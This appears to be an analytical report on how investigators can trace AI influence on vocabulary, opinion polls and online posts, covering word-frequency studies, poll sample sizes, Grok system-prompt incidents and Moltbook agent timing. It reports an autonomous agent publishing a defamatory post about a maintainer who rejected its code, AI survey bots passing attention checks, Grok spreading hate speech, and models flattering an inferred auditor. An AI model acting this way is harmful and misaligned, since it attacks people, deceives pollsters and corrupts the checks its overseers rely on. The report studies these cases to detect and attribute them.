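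This is a minimum because many edited abstracts contain none of the telltale words. If a word is expected to appear in a share *p* of papers but appears in a share *q*, the share that an LLM edited is at least (*q* − *p*) ÷ (1 − *p*). *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing* (Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak, 2026) gives the example of "these", which appeared in 50% of abstracts in December 2025 against an expected 33%. That implies a share of at least 0.17 ÷ 0.67 ≈ 25%. The paper's estimate using many words and the full text of papers is 89%. According to the paper, predictions of how often a word should appear become less reliable each year, since people may pick up the words themselves or start to avoid them.

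Neither study can separate writers who used an LLM from writers who had absorbed its style. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) addressed this in *Empirical evidence of Large Language Model's influence on human spoken communication* by studying unscripted speech, where nobody can paste in a model's text. They analysed transcripts of 824,634 podcast episodes and compared each word that ChatGPT favours with a synthetic control, a combination of other words that had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release and that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids.

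| Type of podcast | Use of "delve" 13–18 months after ChatGPT's release, against the control | Use in the latest six months |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
| Business | +31% | −30% |
| Sample of all types | +9% | −35% |

The rise in science and technology is unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.01), but the 9% rise in the general sample is only a weak tendency. The later fall began around the time a newer model, GPT-4o, became free to use and people started to recognise "delve" as a sign of AI writing. Other favoured words, such as "meticulous" and "boast", stayed above their controls.

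Several further results suggest that ChatGPT was the cause. Words that it favoured more strongly tended to spread more in speech. When Yakura and colleagues repeated the analysis with 28 earlier dates in place of the release date, the most favoured words showed no comparable rise. In an experiment they also ran, 496 people played a picture game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". When participants later described new pictures without the chatbot, they used its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 3% had noticed the pattern in its vocabulary.

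The remaining weakness is that ChatGPT might also have changed people's use of the control words. Even then, the gap would show that the words ChatGPT uses unusually often had become more common relative to the control words.

### Why opinions are harder to trace

"Delve" works as a tracer because the model used it unusually often and few other things would make people say it more. Support for road pricing has no such marker, because someone persuaded by an assistant gives a pollster the same answer as someone persuaded by a neighbour. Petrol prices or a party leader's speech can also change people's answers.

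There is also much less data on opinion than on word use. Researchers can count words in every podcast from every month since 2017, with thousands of other words as possible controls. For opinion on one policy, they may have a few polls a year and a handful of comparable countries. The changes in opinion are smaller too, since a word that starts out rare can become 28 times as common, but support that starts at 46% can only slightly more than double.

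Arguments may be easier to trace than opinions. If the assistant often cites an unusual statistic about road pricing, an investigator can look for it in speeches, phone-ins and open-ended survey answers, and check whether it became common only after the assistant began to use it. This could show that the assistant's arguments had reached the public, but not that they had changed anyone's mind, because people who already supported the policy would be glad to repeat them.

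### What polls can detect

Two separate polls have an 80% chance of detecting a change of *d* if each has about 2 × (2.8 ÷ *d*)² × *p*(1 − *p*) respondents, where *p* is the level of support. With support near 50%, detecting a one-point change requires about 39,000 people in each poll. Polling the same people twice requires fewer respondents, because most of them will not have changed their minds. The last column assumes a correlation of 0.8 between a person's two answers.

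| Change in support | Respondents per wave, new people each time | Respondents per wave, same people |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 2,450 | 490 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 1,960 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 7,840 |
| 0.5 points | 156,800 | 31,360 |

These figures are for perfect random samples. Pollsters weight their samples to match the population, which can easily raise the required sample size by a fifth. Difference-in-differences needs four polls instead of two, which doubles the number of people needed in each. With 1,000 people per poll, the estimate of one point in the two-country example would have a margin of error of more than 6 points.

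A larger sample does not reduce errors that all polls share. Morris (2026) calculates in *The bad news — and good news — about how the polls did* that Democrats beat their final polling averages in the 2026 midterms by 3.5 points on average, while polls have typically missed by 2.8 points in one direction or the other since 1998. An error that stays the same between two survey waves cancels out when an investigator subtracts one result from the other, but a change in who answers the surveys can look like a change in opinion.

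AI can distort the polls used to measure public opinion. In 2025 Sean Westwood built an AI agent that posed as a survey respondent and passed 99.8% of attention checks, the questions pollsters use to catch careless or automated answers. *The 2026 Midterms Will Be Uniquely Difficult for Polls* (Dimock, 2026) lists fake respondents among the threats to that year's polls, along with synthetic surveys, which use AI-generated answers in place of people's.

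Fake respondents are a particular problem for this kind of investigation because their answers may reflect the model's own lean. Suppose people use an assistant to fill in paid surveys, and it comes to supply 5% of the answers. If 80% of its answers favour road pricing and true support stays at 46%, the poll will show 0.95 × 46 + 0.05 × 80 = 47.7%. An update that made the assistant more favourable would push the figure higher. The investigator would see measured opinion follow the model's lean, as the steering hypothesis predicts, even though nobody had changed their mind. Surveys that recruit people by post from a list of addresses, or interview them in person, are much harder to contaminate this way.

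### The argument from the 2026 midterms

Tadepalli argues that if AI persuasion worked in real elections, its effect should have been visible in the 2026 midterms. Campaigns spent at least $187 million promoting AI-generated ads, more than 3,000 times as much as in the 2024 cycle, and 90% of the ads came from Republican-affiliated groups (Deck 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Tadepalli reasons that if the ads had persuaded people, there should have been a late swing to the Republicans that polls partly missed, but polls underestimated the Democrats instead.

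The polling miss is poor evidence about persuasion in either direction. A gap between polls and results may come from late events or from mistakes in the polls, the political scientist Costas Panagopoulos told Newsweek (Stevenson, 2026, *Biggest polling misses of the 2026 midterm elections*). Morris attributes most of this gap to pollsters' guesses about who would vote. In his own September and October polls, people who said they would definitely vote favoured Democrats by 15.2 points, close to the 14-point lead expected in the final count. A miss of that kind would have occurred whether or not the ads persuaded anyone. Ads that worked early in the campaign would have left no gap, because the polls would already have included their effect.

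A better test compares how particular groups planned to vote with how they voted. In Morris's mid-October poll, 89% of Trump's 2024 supporters who said they would definitely vote backed Republicans for the House. Among his 2024 supporters who voted, the figure was 91%, a difference within the margin of error. This is good evidence against a large late swing, so it supports Tadepalli's conclusion better than the direction of the miss does. The comparison can't rule out a gain of a point or two, and there is no way to know how Republicans would have done without the ads.

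Tadepalli's figures on text messages are more informative because they measure reach directly. One campaign reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied to its chatbot, and that 10 to 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 170 to 340 people for every 100,000 targeted. Even if a long conversation won over one in ten of them, the campaign would gain at most 34 votes.

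None of this tests whether the assistants people already use have a political lean that affects votes. In Convovo's forced-choice test, OpenAI's GPT named the Democrat 97% of the time. If that preference had carried over into ordinary conversations and persuaded people late in the campaign, it would have helped produce the miss that Tadepalli cites as evidence against AI persuasion. But the effect would have been far too small to identify from the miss. Pew found that 8% of adults used chatbots for election information, so even a 5-point shift among all of them would have moved the national figure by only 0.4 points.

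## Separating the model from the instructions it is given

An assistant may favour road pricing because of its training, because of its system prompt, or because the prompt brings out something in that particular model. Users see the same answers in each case. To separate the causes, an investigator can run a crossed test, putting the same questions to that model and another, each with and without the operator's prompt, and comparing how strongly the answers favour road pricing.

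The figures in this table are invented and show lean towards road pricing, in points. The product people use is Model A with the operator's prompt, and it leans 10 points in every row.

| Cause of the lean | A, no prompt | A, operator's prompt | B, no prompt | B, operator's prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| The prompt | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Each adds a part | 6 | 10 | 0 | 4 |
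| Only the two together | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Something both models share | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

When the lean appears only when the model and prompt are combined, removing either one removes all 10 points, so the lean can't be divided into a share for each. An investigator can check for a joint effect by subtracting the prompt's effect on model B from its effect on model A. This gives (10 − 0) − (0 − 0) = 10 when only the combination leans, and (10 − 6) − (4 − 0) = 0 when each adds a part. The check needs a lot of data because it combines the random errors of four averages. Detecting a joint effect of 0.5 SD takes about 4 × (2.8 ÷ 0.5)² ≈ 125 answers in each of the four conditions, whereas detecting a lean of that size in a single condition takes only 31.

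### Prompts that affect models differently

Joint effects occur in practice. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, chatbots tried to change people's minds about immigration or the minimum wage. Some were instructed simply to persuade, and others to persuade with information. The table shows how far they moved support, in percentage points, in two experiments.

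| Company's models | First experiment, plain → information | Second experiment, plain → information |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 4, then 4.5) | 18.5 → 19.2 | 17.4 → 20.3 |
| Google (Gemini 2.5 Flash, then 3) | 16.4 → 18.2 | 15.9 → 13.6 |
| xAI (Grok 4 both times) | 14.8 → 15.6 | 10.4 → 13.7 |
| OpenAI (GPT-4.1, then GPT-5) | 17.1 → 12.7 | 20.4 → 11.0 |

Averaged over the four models in the first experiment, the two instructions were about equally persuasive, at 16.7 and 16.4 points. But the information instruction made GPT-4.1 less persuasive by 4.4 points, with a margin of error of about 3. GPT-5's drop was larger but less certain, with a margin of almost 10. A prompt's effect on lean could also vary between models, though these figures measure only persuasiveness.

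In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) used system prompts to tell models to take a left-wing or right-wing position, then asked them 200 yes-or-no questions. Most models, including GPT-4.1, gave nearly the same answers either way, but GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano and the small Gemma 2 changed their answers markedly. An investigator who tested a suspicious prompt only on GPT-4.1 might wrongly conclude that it was harmless.

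The analysis can also hide a joint effect of model and prompt. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) tests each of 13 models with eight families of prompts, but its main analysis assumes that a given prompt changes every model's score by the same amount, so any joint effect would count as random error. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) estimates that testing every combination of its settings would take millions of evaluations per model. It samples combinations instead, and acknowledges that this cannot identify every joint effect. An investigation of one product needs only the operator's prompt, a plain prompt and a few models.

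### The audit of "Explain this post"

The clearest published case of tracing a model's lean to an instruction is the audit by Tsirtsis and colleagues of "Explain this post", the Grok feature on X. The researchers took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts about abortion, each from a different account. They put each post's address into X's published prompt template and sent the prompt to a Grok 4.1 model through xAI's API, with web search on. They collected five answers per post, each containing three one-sentence claims, and used GPT-5.4 to label the resulting 1,170 claims as for abortion, against it or neutral.

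When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When the post was pro-life, most claims supported it and only 4% opposed it. The researchers summarised the imbalance with two measures:

- support bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)
- opposition bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-choice post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-life post)

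The researchers then repeated the audit four times, each time leaving out one of the template's four guidelines. The guideline that affected the results was the one calling for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives if necessary", where "based" is slang for indifferent to fashionable opinion.

| Measure | With the full prompt (95% interval) | Increase due to that guideline (95% interval) |
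|---|---|---|
| Support bias | 0.24 (0.09 to 0.38) | 0.20 (0.11 to 0.28) |
| Opposition bias | 0.04 (0.01 to 0.08) | 0.05 (0.02 to 0.08) |

The guideline accounted for about five-sixths of the support bias (0.20 ÷ 0.24), and without it neither bias was distinguishable from zero. No other guideline significantly raised both biases. A guideline asking for relevant context increased the number of neutral claims, and one asking for scientific studies reduced it.

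The effect of removing the guideline is better evidence than the bias itself. A support bias of 0.24 might arise because the pro-life posts in the sample made points that were easier to back with facts. But the researchers used the same posts with and without the guideline, so differences between posts cannot explain the 0.20 change. Using the same posts is probably also why the interval for that change is narrower.

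Comparing the two conditions also cancels any constant slant in the AI judge. That matters because Tsirtsis and colleagues report no check of its labels against human ones, and one of the five anti-abortion examples in its instructions is a duplicate. An error would remain if the guideline made Grok blunter and the judge labeled bluntness as opposition to abortion. The judge's examples also count some factual statements as taking a side, such as a comparison of the risks of dying from abortion and childbirth. The bias therefore partly reflects which facts Grok chose, and doesn't show that any of them were false.

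The sample is small. Because claims about the same post resemble one another, the interval around 0.24 is, by a rough calculation, as wide as about 170 independent claims would give. The posts date from 2016 and all concern one topic. The audit is also a reconstruction that tested the published template on one model through the API. X may use a different model or an altered prompt in the feature itself.

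Removing guidelines one at a time also has a limit. The researchers tested only five of the 16 possible combinations of the four guidelines. If two guidelines had each been enough to cause the bias, removing either one would have changed nothing. The researchers also didn't test the "mainstream narratives" guideline alone, which would show whether it causes the bias without the others.

The audit's biggest gap is that it changed the instructions but not the model. The guideline does not mention abortion, so something in Grok's training or search results must have connected challenging the mainstream with the pro-life side. A full crossed test would also give the same template to other models, such as GPT and Gemini. If they tilted the same way, the guideline would be enough to explain the bias. If they didn't, the bias would come from the combination of X's wording and Grok.

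### The Grok incidents of May and July 2025

xAI, the company that develops Grok, blamed instructions for two failures in 2025, but of very different kinds. On 14 May, Grok began to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations on X. According to IT-Online, xAI said that an unauthorised change to the prompt had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* (2025) reports that the change had bypassed code review and that xAI did not name the person responsible. Grok did give users a version of the wording, but chatbots can invent such details.

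On 8 July, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that an update the night before had accidentally restored old instructions for 16 hours. After experiments that probably resembled the removal test, xAI blamed three lines in those instructions: not to fear offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and language of the post Grok was answering, and to reply like an engaging human. xAI said these lines made Grok reinforce whatever leanings were already in the conversation, including hate speech.

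The May instruction apparently contained the opinion, so any model that obeyed it should have expressed it, but the July lines contained no opinion. If xAI is right that the extremism came from users' posts, an auditor who tested those lines on polite conversations might have found nothing wrong. A crossed test of the July failure would therefore need to vary the conversations, from harmless to hostile, as well as the prompts and models. However, Engadget reports that some replies contained Nazi references nobody had prompted, which fits xAI's explanation less well.

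After the May incident, xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub. Outsiders could therefore see an instruction added in early July to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" (quoted in Fortune, 2025). But the programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about offending people was missing from the published history, which xAI updated by hand. Anyone trying to reproduce the failure from the published prompts would have lacked an instruction that xAI considered a cause.

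| What xAI said | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|
| Someone changed the prompt on 14 May | The change in Grok's replies, but not the new wording |
| That person acted without permission | Nothing |
| Three old lines caused the July failure | The lines' effect on models available through an API, but not with the full prompt and code in use that day |
| An update restored the lines by accident | Nothing |
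| Grok's prompts are public | The published history, which lacked one of the three lines |

Outsiders have sometimes seen more of a system's instructions. In February 2025, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*, X users discovered a prompt change that stopped Grok from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation.

Musk, who owns xAI, gave two other explanations in July. On the 9th he said that Grok had been too compliant with users. On the 12th, in a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he wrote that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but there was "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". The users' requests, the instructions and the model could all have been necessary to produce the rants.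 Comparing answers from before and after that week would not separate the effect of the instructions from that of the model, because according to PolitiFact, Musk also replaced Grok 3 with Grok 4 on 9 July.

The New York Times avoided this problem by putting 41 political questions to Grok through the API with system prompts from different dates, as The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes. By the 11 July prompt, answers to more than half the questions had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok sold to businesses, which did not have these instructions, answered much more neutrally. This is good evidence that the prompts moved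 Grok's answers, though not always in the direction Musk wanted. But the reporters could test only the prompts they had, so they may not have reproduced exactly what users saw.

### Other causes that can look like the model

A crossed test attributes to the model any lean that stays when the instructions change. Some of these leans have other causes.

An investigator can control for the effect of retrieved web pages by turning search off or by giving every model the same saved pages. When users asked Grok 4 for its opinion, it often looked up Musk's. In a statement quoted by Willison, xAI explained that the model reasoned that an AI has no opinions, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said. According to The Decoder, the published prompt contained no instruction to do this. Turning search off should remove such a lean, but that would not show that the web pages alone caused it, because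 the model chose what to search for.

**Planted material.** Suppose an assistant leans 12 points towards road pricing with search on and 4 points with it off. The investigator saves the pages the assistant retrieved and finds that several come from new websites that repeat the same unusual statistic. Replacing those pages with others on the subject cuts the lean to 5 points, so the suspect sites account for about 7 of the 12. This doesn't show that the sites were built to influence AI systems, since a campaign may have written them for human readers. The material may also not come from a campaign. xAI said that when users asked Grok 4 for its surname, its searches found a viral meme about "MechaHitler".

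To check whether planted pages in the training data affected a model, an investigator can compare versions trained before and after the pages appeared, but the developer will have made other changes between versions too. A conclusive test would require retraining the model without those pages. Outsiders can do this only if the model's data and training code are public.

A new account with memory off removes the personal history that the memory audit studied, but models also respond to clues in the question. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models answered more like Democrats under standard test prompts, but adjusted to whoever seemed to be asking. The standard prompt itself suggested a certain kind of person. Clues unrelated to the topic can also matter. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026), Grok was the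 only system whose answers about guns followed the user's identity on abortion. Varying the apparent asker, as well as the model and the prompt, shows which part of the political lean remains for everyone.

**Silent updates.** If an investigator tests the operator's prompt on Monday and the plain prompt on Friday, a model update on Wednesday can look like an effect of the prompt. Running all the conditions at the same time, in random order, prevents this. The permutation test can detect a later change in the product, but Kröger and Barkett assume a fixed model, so the test can't show whether the company changed the model or the prompt. To tell which changed, the investigator can also send the questions, with a constant prompt, to the newest model available through the API. If only the product's answers change, the prompt or another product setting is the likely cause. If both change, a model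 update is more likely. This works only if the company uses the same model in the product and the API.

No outside test isolates deliberate training as a cause. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* compares Grok 3 with Grok 4.3 and finds that the releases differ in whom they answer and what they tell them, but concludes that xAI's intentions are "not observable from the outside". Musk's complaint about the foundation model shows why this matters. If a company fails to get the answers it wants with a prompt and then gets them by retraining, the effect measured by a crossed test will move from the instructions to the model, even though the same people made the decision.

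## Telling an agent that acts on its own from one a person directs

In February 2026, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular Python charting library. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it because matplotlib requires a human who understands each change, and because he had set the task aside for new programmers. The agent then researched his past work and published a 1,100-word blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and protecting "his little fiefdom".

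Although an attack on one programmer is not a shift in public opinion, an investigator who finds an agent posting in favour of road pricing also has to work out whether a person told it to.

### What Shambaugh could find out

In his blog post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Shambaugh said he did not know who ran the agent, which model it used or how its owner had configured it. The agent appeared to run on OpenClaw, free software that lets a model act for long periods with little supervision. Willison (2026) noted that the code was clearly AI-generated and that the account's profile had the crustacean emoji associated with OpenClaw. Shambaugh thought it likely that nobody had told the agent to attack him.

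In his second post, Shambaugh considered it possible that a person had asked for the attack, or that it had followed from the agent's SOUL.md. This file describes an OpenClaw agent's personality, and both the owner and the agent can edit it. The Decoder's *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents* pointed out that he could not prove either explanation.

Shambaugh then examined the agent's activity on GitHub, the site where programmers share code. It had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and published the attack 8 hours in. He considered this good evidence that the agent was acting autonomously. The pattern is good evidence that no person was typing everything, but a person could still have directed the whole run with one message.

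The operator later came forward anonymously in a post on the agent's blog. According to the post, which Shambaugh quotes, the agent was a "social experiment" in fixing scientific software. The operator said they mostly sent it replies of five to ten words, such as "you respond, dont ask me", and had neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. When the agent reported complaints, the operator told it to be more professional, but left it running for six days after the attack.

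The operator also released the SOUL.md file, which described the agent as a "scientific programming God". It instructed the agent to have strong opinions, support free speech and not "stand down" when it was right, but also not to "be an asshole". Nothing in the file mentioned retaliation, but the file could still have led to it, since the guideline that biased Grok's explanations of abortion posts did not mention abortion either.

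Shambaugh weighed three explanations.

| Explanation | His estimate | Some of the evidence for it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without direction | 75% | It researched and wrote faster than a person could, later apologised, and attacked nobody else |
| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | The operator could send messages throughout, stayed anonymous and waited six days to come forward |
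| A person wrote the attack or prompted a chatbot for it | 5% | Nobody had seen an agent do this before |

Readers objected that nobody had proved the agent acted autonomously. One of them, Daniel Feenberg, argued in a comment on *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) that we can't know the attack was autonomous without seeing the prompt. He is right that there is no proof. Nobody has independently checked the operator's account, and outsiders have activity logs only from GitHub. The agent published a matching copy of most of the SOUL.md file, but this is weak confirmation because the operator controlled the agent.

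Later writers can easily report a 75% estimate as fact. *No One to Blame* (2026) describes the incident as an autonomous attack, citing Shambaugh's report. An investigator who treated the two as separate confirmations would count the same evidence twice.

Even if nobody ordered the attack, the model may not be its only cause. Shambaugh's 75% covers both an operator who wrote a combative file and an agent that made the file combative through its own edits. In the first case, the operator's standing instructions contributed to the attack, much as a system prompt would. The operator could not say when the lines about free speech and not standing down had appeared, so a dated history of the file would be valuable evidence.

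Investigators could also run each of several models with OpenClaw's default file and with the combative one, reject a contribution in each run, and count the attacks. But the operator had switched between models from several companies, so outsiders don't know which one wrote the post. The test could also easily miss rare behaviour. If one rejection in 1,000 leads to an attack, 100 trials have a 90% chance of producing none.

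### Reading the timing of posts

When thousands of agents are posting, investigators can't examine each one as closely as Shambaugh examined his. Li (2026, *The Moltbook Illusion*) tried to use the timing of posts to automatically separate agents acting on their own from those directed by people. Moltbook is a forum for AI agents that opened in late January 2026 and became famous when its agents appeared to discuss their own consciousness, start a religion and declare humanity obsolete. Its database was unsecured, so people could post as any agent, and about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed to have.

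OpenClaw has a "heartbeat", a timer that wakes an agent to do its routine tasks. Li understood Moltbook's instructions to require at least four hours between visits. An agent left alone should therefore post at fairly even intervals, while a person might prompt it at any time. Li measured how regularly each account posted using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts divided by the average gap.

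| Gaps between posts, in hours | Average | Standard deviation | Coefficient of variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0, 4.1, 3.9, 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| 0.2, 12, 0.5, 3.3 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

Li classified accounts below 0.5 as autonomous, such as the first, and accounts above 1.0 as human-influenced, such as the second. Among the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% fell in between. Li also traced six themes that attracted wide attention, including the religion and the claims of consciousness, and found that none started with a clearly autonomous account.

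The method could not classify the other 82% of accounts because they had posted too little, so the human-influenced accounts were only about 10% of all accounts and the autonomous ones about 3%. Shambaugh appears to cite the same result when he says an estimated 54% of Moltbook activity came from humans posing as bots. But the 54% is a share of classified accounts, not of activity, and it covers any human influence, including prompting a real agent.

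### Why irregular timing does not reveal a person

An agent that nobody is directing can easily post at irregular times. Li describes such an agent as deciding at each heartbeat whether to post. If it posts with probability *p*, the coefficient of variation of the intervals between its posts is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats scores 0.71, and one that posts at a tenth scores 0.95. Only an agent that posts at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats would usually count as autonomous. An agent that reacts to events occurring at random would score about 1, which is the threshold for human influence.

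Li acknowledges that technical problems with the computers hosting agents could also make their posting irregular. Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, looks instead for comments posted too soon after the previous one for a person to have typed them in between. One agent posted a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its last, though a person could still have told it what to argue.

Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found that 99 of the 100 most active long-running agents on Moltbook kept irregular schedules. Typical gaps between their actions were under four minutes, and the busiest agent performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. These accounts were plainly automated despite their irregular schedules. The study is not an exact test of Li's thresholds because it counted both comments and posts, while Li counted only posts. It also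 gives the default heartbeat as 30 minutes, not four hours.

The shutdown of Moltbook after the security breach creates a further problem. Li says it lasted 44 hours, but the times given, from 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February, are about 68 hours apart. Li mentions removing only gaps shorter than a second, so the shutdown seems to count as a gap between posts. If an agent posted exactly every four hours before and after the shutdown, with 60 gaps of 4 hours and one of 68, its coefficient of variation would be 1.6, and Li's method would call it human-influenced despite its regular schedule. Even a 44-hour gap would give 1.1.

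### Checking the method against other evidence

Li had no set of posts known to be prompted or unprompted, so Li checked the method indirectly by comparing irregular timing with two other possible signs of human influence. One came from the content of posts, such as advertising or announcements that a task was complete, and the other from the X accounts of the agents' owners. If all three reflected human influence, they should tend to occur together. On a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (perfect), the association with timing was 0.04 for each sign, and neither result was statistically significant. Li concludes that the signals capture separate aspects of human involvement, but the result could be the same if timing did not measure human involvement at all.

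Li relies mainly on what happened after the shutdown but gives conflicting versions of which agents returned first. One version is that human-influenced agents did, based on the irregular timing of 87.7% of accounts that posted in the first six hours, compared with 36.9% overall. The other is that autonomous agents did, based on their making up 47.9% of accounts from 3 to 6 February, compared with 9.2% around the time of the shutdown.

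Both figures can be correct because they cover different periods. Attentive owners may have reconnected their agents within six hours, and agents on regular schedules may have become common over the following days. The calculations also seem to differ: the first figure probably uses each account's timing over the whole study, which includes the long shutdown gap for accounts that had posted before it, while the second appears to use only gaps within a three-day window that began after the shutdown. If so, the shutdown may have produced part of the 87.7%. Someone could check this by repeating the analysis without that gap, using Li's published code and data.

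Li's explanations of the two figures are harder to reconcile. Li writes that the restart cancelled every agent's login, so owners had to reconnect their agents by hand, but also that agents on a heartbeat needed no reconnection. If every agent did need its owner to reconnect it, the order in which agents returned shows which owners were paying attention, which is weak evidence about who had been choosing what the agents posted.

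Li also treats a theme's decline after the restart as a sign that people had been promoting it. Posts about the religion became 2.9 times less common, and posts about consciousness became 2.5 times less common. But the phrase "my human" became 3.9 times less common, and Li attributes that phrase to suggestions in Moltbook's instructions to agents. A theme can therefore decline even if people didn't prompt the posts.

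Researchers could test the timing method more directly on agents whose history they know. They could run 100 agents, send half of them instructions at unpredictable times, leave the other half alone, and measure how often the method correctly identifies which agents received instructions.

### Why a regular schedule does not reveal who chose the opinion

Even if the method identified every agent that runs on a timer, it could not show who had chosen the agent's opinions. *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026) describes Moltbook agents that ran every 20 minutes and followed a routine the researchers had written. An owner could also add a sentence supporting road pricing to an agent's file and then leave the agent alone for a month. Its activity would be regularly timed even though the opinion came from its owner.

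The opinion may also come from the platform. Zerhoudi and colleagues explain that OpenClaw agents on Moltbook regularly download a checklist from the site and follow it. Moltbook can therefore change the behaviour of thousands of agents with different owners by editing one file. After it redesigned the checklist in March, the number of posts per day halved. If many agents began to praise road pricing on the same day, an investigator would need to compare old and new versions of the site's instructions before blaming the agents' owners or models. Zerhoudi and colleagues found six changes to Moltbook's instructions by comparing copies in a public web archive.

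### Could a hidden instruction explain any post?

*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that outsiders can never tell from a post whether a person directed it. Let *z* be 0 if an agent wrote a post on its own and 1 if a person directed it, and let *X* be everything an outsider can observe, including the text, timing, votes and replies. The argument has four steps.

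1. Take any post that an agent wrote on its own.
2. An operator could have privately told an agent to write about that subject, in that style, at about that time.
3. The result could have been the same *X*.
4. Therefore *X* does not determine *z*.

This is a sound objection to anyone who claims proof from posts alone. But one possible explanation can be more probable than another. If an agent replies to 1,000 posts on 1,000 subjects in a day, an operator could have dictated every reply, but hardly anyone would go to the trouble.

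A steady lean is different because a single sentence in a private file can produce it. If half of the agents instructed to promote road pricing would post about it every day, and only 1 in 200 other agents would, then daily posting is 100 times as likely from an agent with such instructions as from one without them. The argument therefore weakens the evidence from a steady lean most, since a short hidden instruction could plausibly explain it, and this is the pattern that matters most to an investigation of public opinion.

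Zerhoudi and colleagues allow one exception for very fast reactions. Suppose a minister unexpectedly announces a road-pricing scheme, and 20 seconds later an agent publishes a detailed defence of it. Nobody had time to read the announcement, write an instruction and send it, so the agent probably reacted without live direction. But its owner may have told it weeks earlier to defend road pricing whenever the subject came up. A slow reaction doesn't prove that a person directed the agent, because the agent may not have been running when the news broke.

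Using automatic text searches, Zerhoudi and colleagues found that 26.8% of posts appeared to disclose private information, such as passwords, locations or the operator's identity. If an agent accidentally published its instructions, they would be much better evidence of whether a person directs it than the timing of its posts. But the lack of such a disclosure is not evidence that the agent has no such instructions.

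Zerhoudi and colleagues ranked 46,872 agents by features of their accounts, such as a verified email address and a link to an owner. Agents that posted only once made up 18% of the top group and 52% of the bottom group. Account details therefore help to predict behaviour, but they don't show which group's owners gave more instructions, since a verified email address doesn't show that an owner dictates posts.

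For road pricing, grouping agents by model would be more useful. Suppose an investigator finds 300 agents that run on one model and 300 similar agents that run on another, all with unrelated owners and different jobs. If far more of the first group favour the policy, separate hidden instructions from hundreds of owners would be a poor explanation. With groups of this size, the investigator would usually detect a difference of about 11 percentage points. The result could still mislead if owners who favour road pricing tend to choose the first model, or if agents copy one another's posts. The investigator would also need to know reliably which model each agent uses.

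### Tracing an agent to an account

People harmed by an agent can see what it did but not who runs it. The company that hosts its model knows which account is using the model, but can't see what the agent is doing elsewhere. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) propose a way to link an agent's actions to the account running it.

1. An authorised body, such as a law-enforcement agency or a platform's abuse team, places distinctive content where the agent will read it.
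2. It records when the agent read the content.
3. It asks each company that might host the model to search its logs from around that time.
4. The company looks for sessions containing the content and identifies the accounts behind them.

The content placed in a conversation can be a unique reference code. In tests where operators did not filter what their agents read, searches found every code. An operator trying to hide could remove or reword such codes, so the researchers also tested combinations of ordinary features, such as subject and tone, which survive rewording better. When they put five features in a conversation and required at least three to match, their system recognised 96.4% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of unmarked ones. Recognition fell to 19.2% when an operator knew the list of possible features and rewrote any that appeared.

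Even a low rate of false matches can implicate many people. If 10,000 unrelated conversations are under way, a 1.5% rate produces 150 false matches. A stricter setting with nine features recognised 79.0% of marked conversations and wrongly matched 0.2% of the others, which would produce 20 false matches. If the errors are independent, repeating that test with new content and keeping only accounts that match both times would usually remove all 20, but it would find the right account only 62% of the time (0.79²). A match is a reason to investigate an account, and Chocron and colleagues recommend that companies review matches before acting on them.

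The method does not cover agents whose owners run the model on their own computers, and it works only if companies keep logs and cooperate. In the matplotlib case, reaching the agent would have been easy, since it read replies on GitHub. But its operator used several companies' models, so investigators might have had to ask each company to search its logs.

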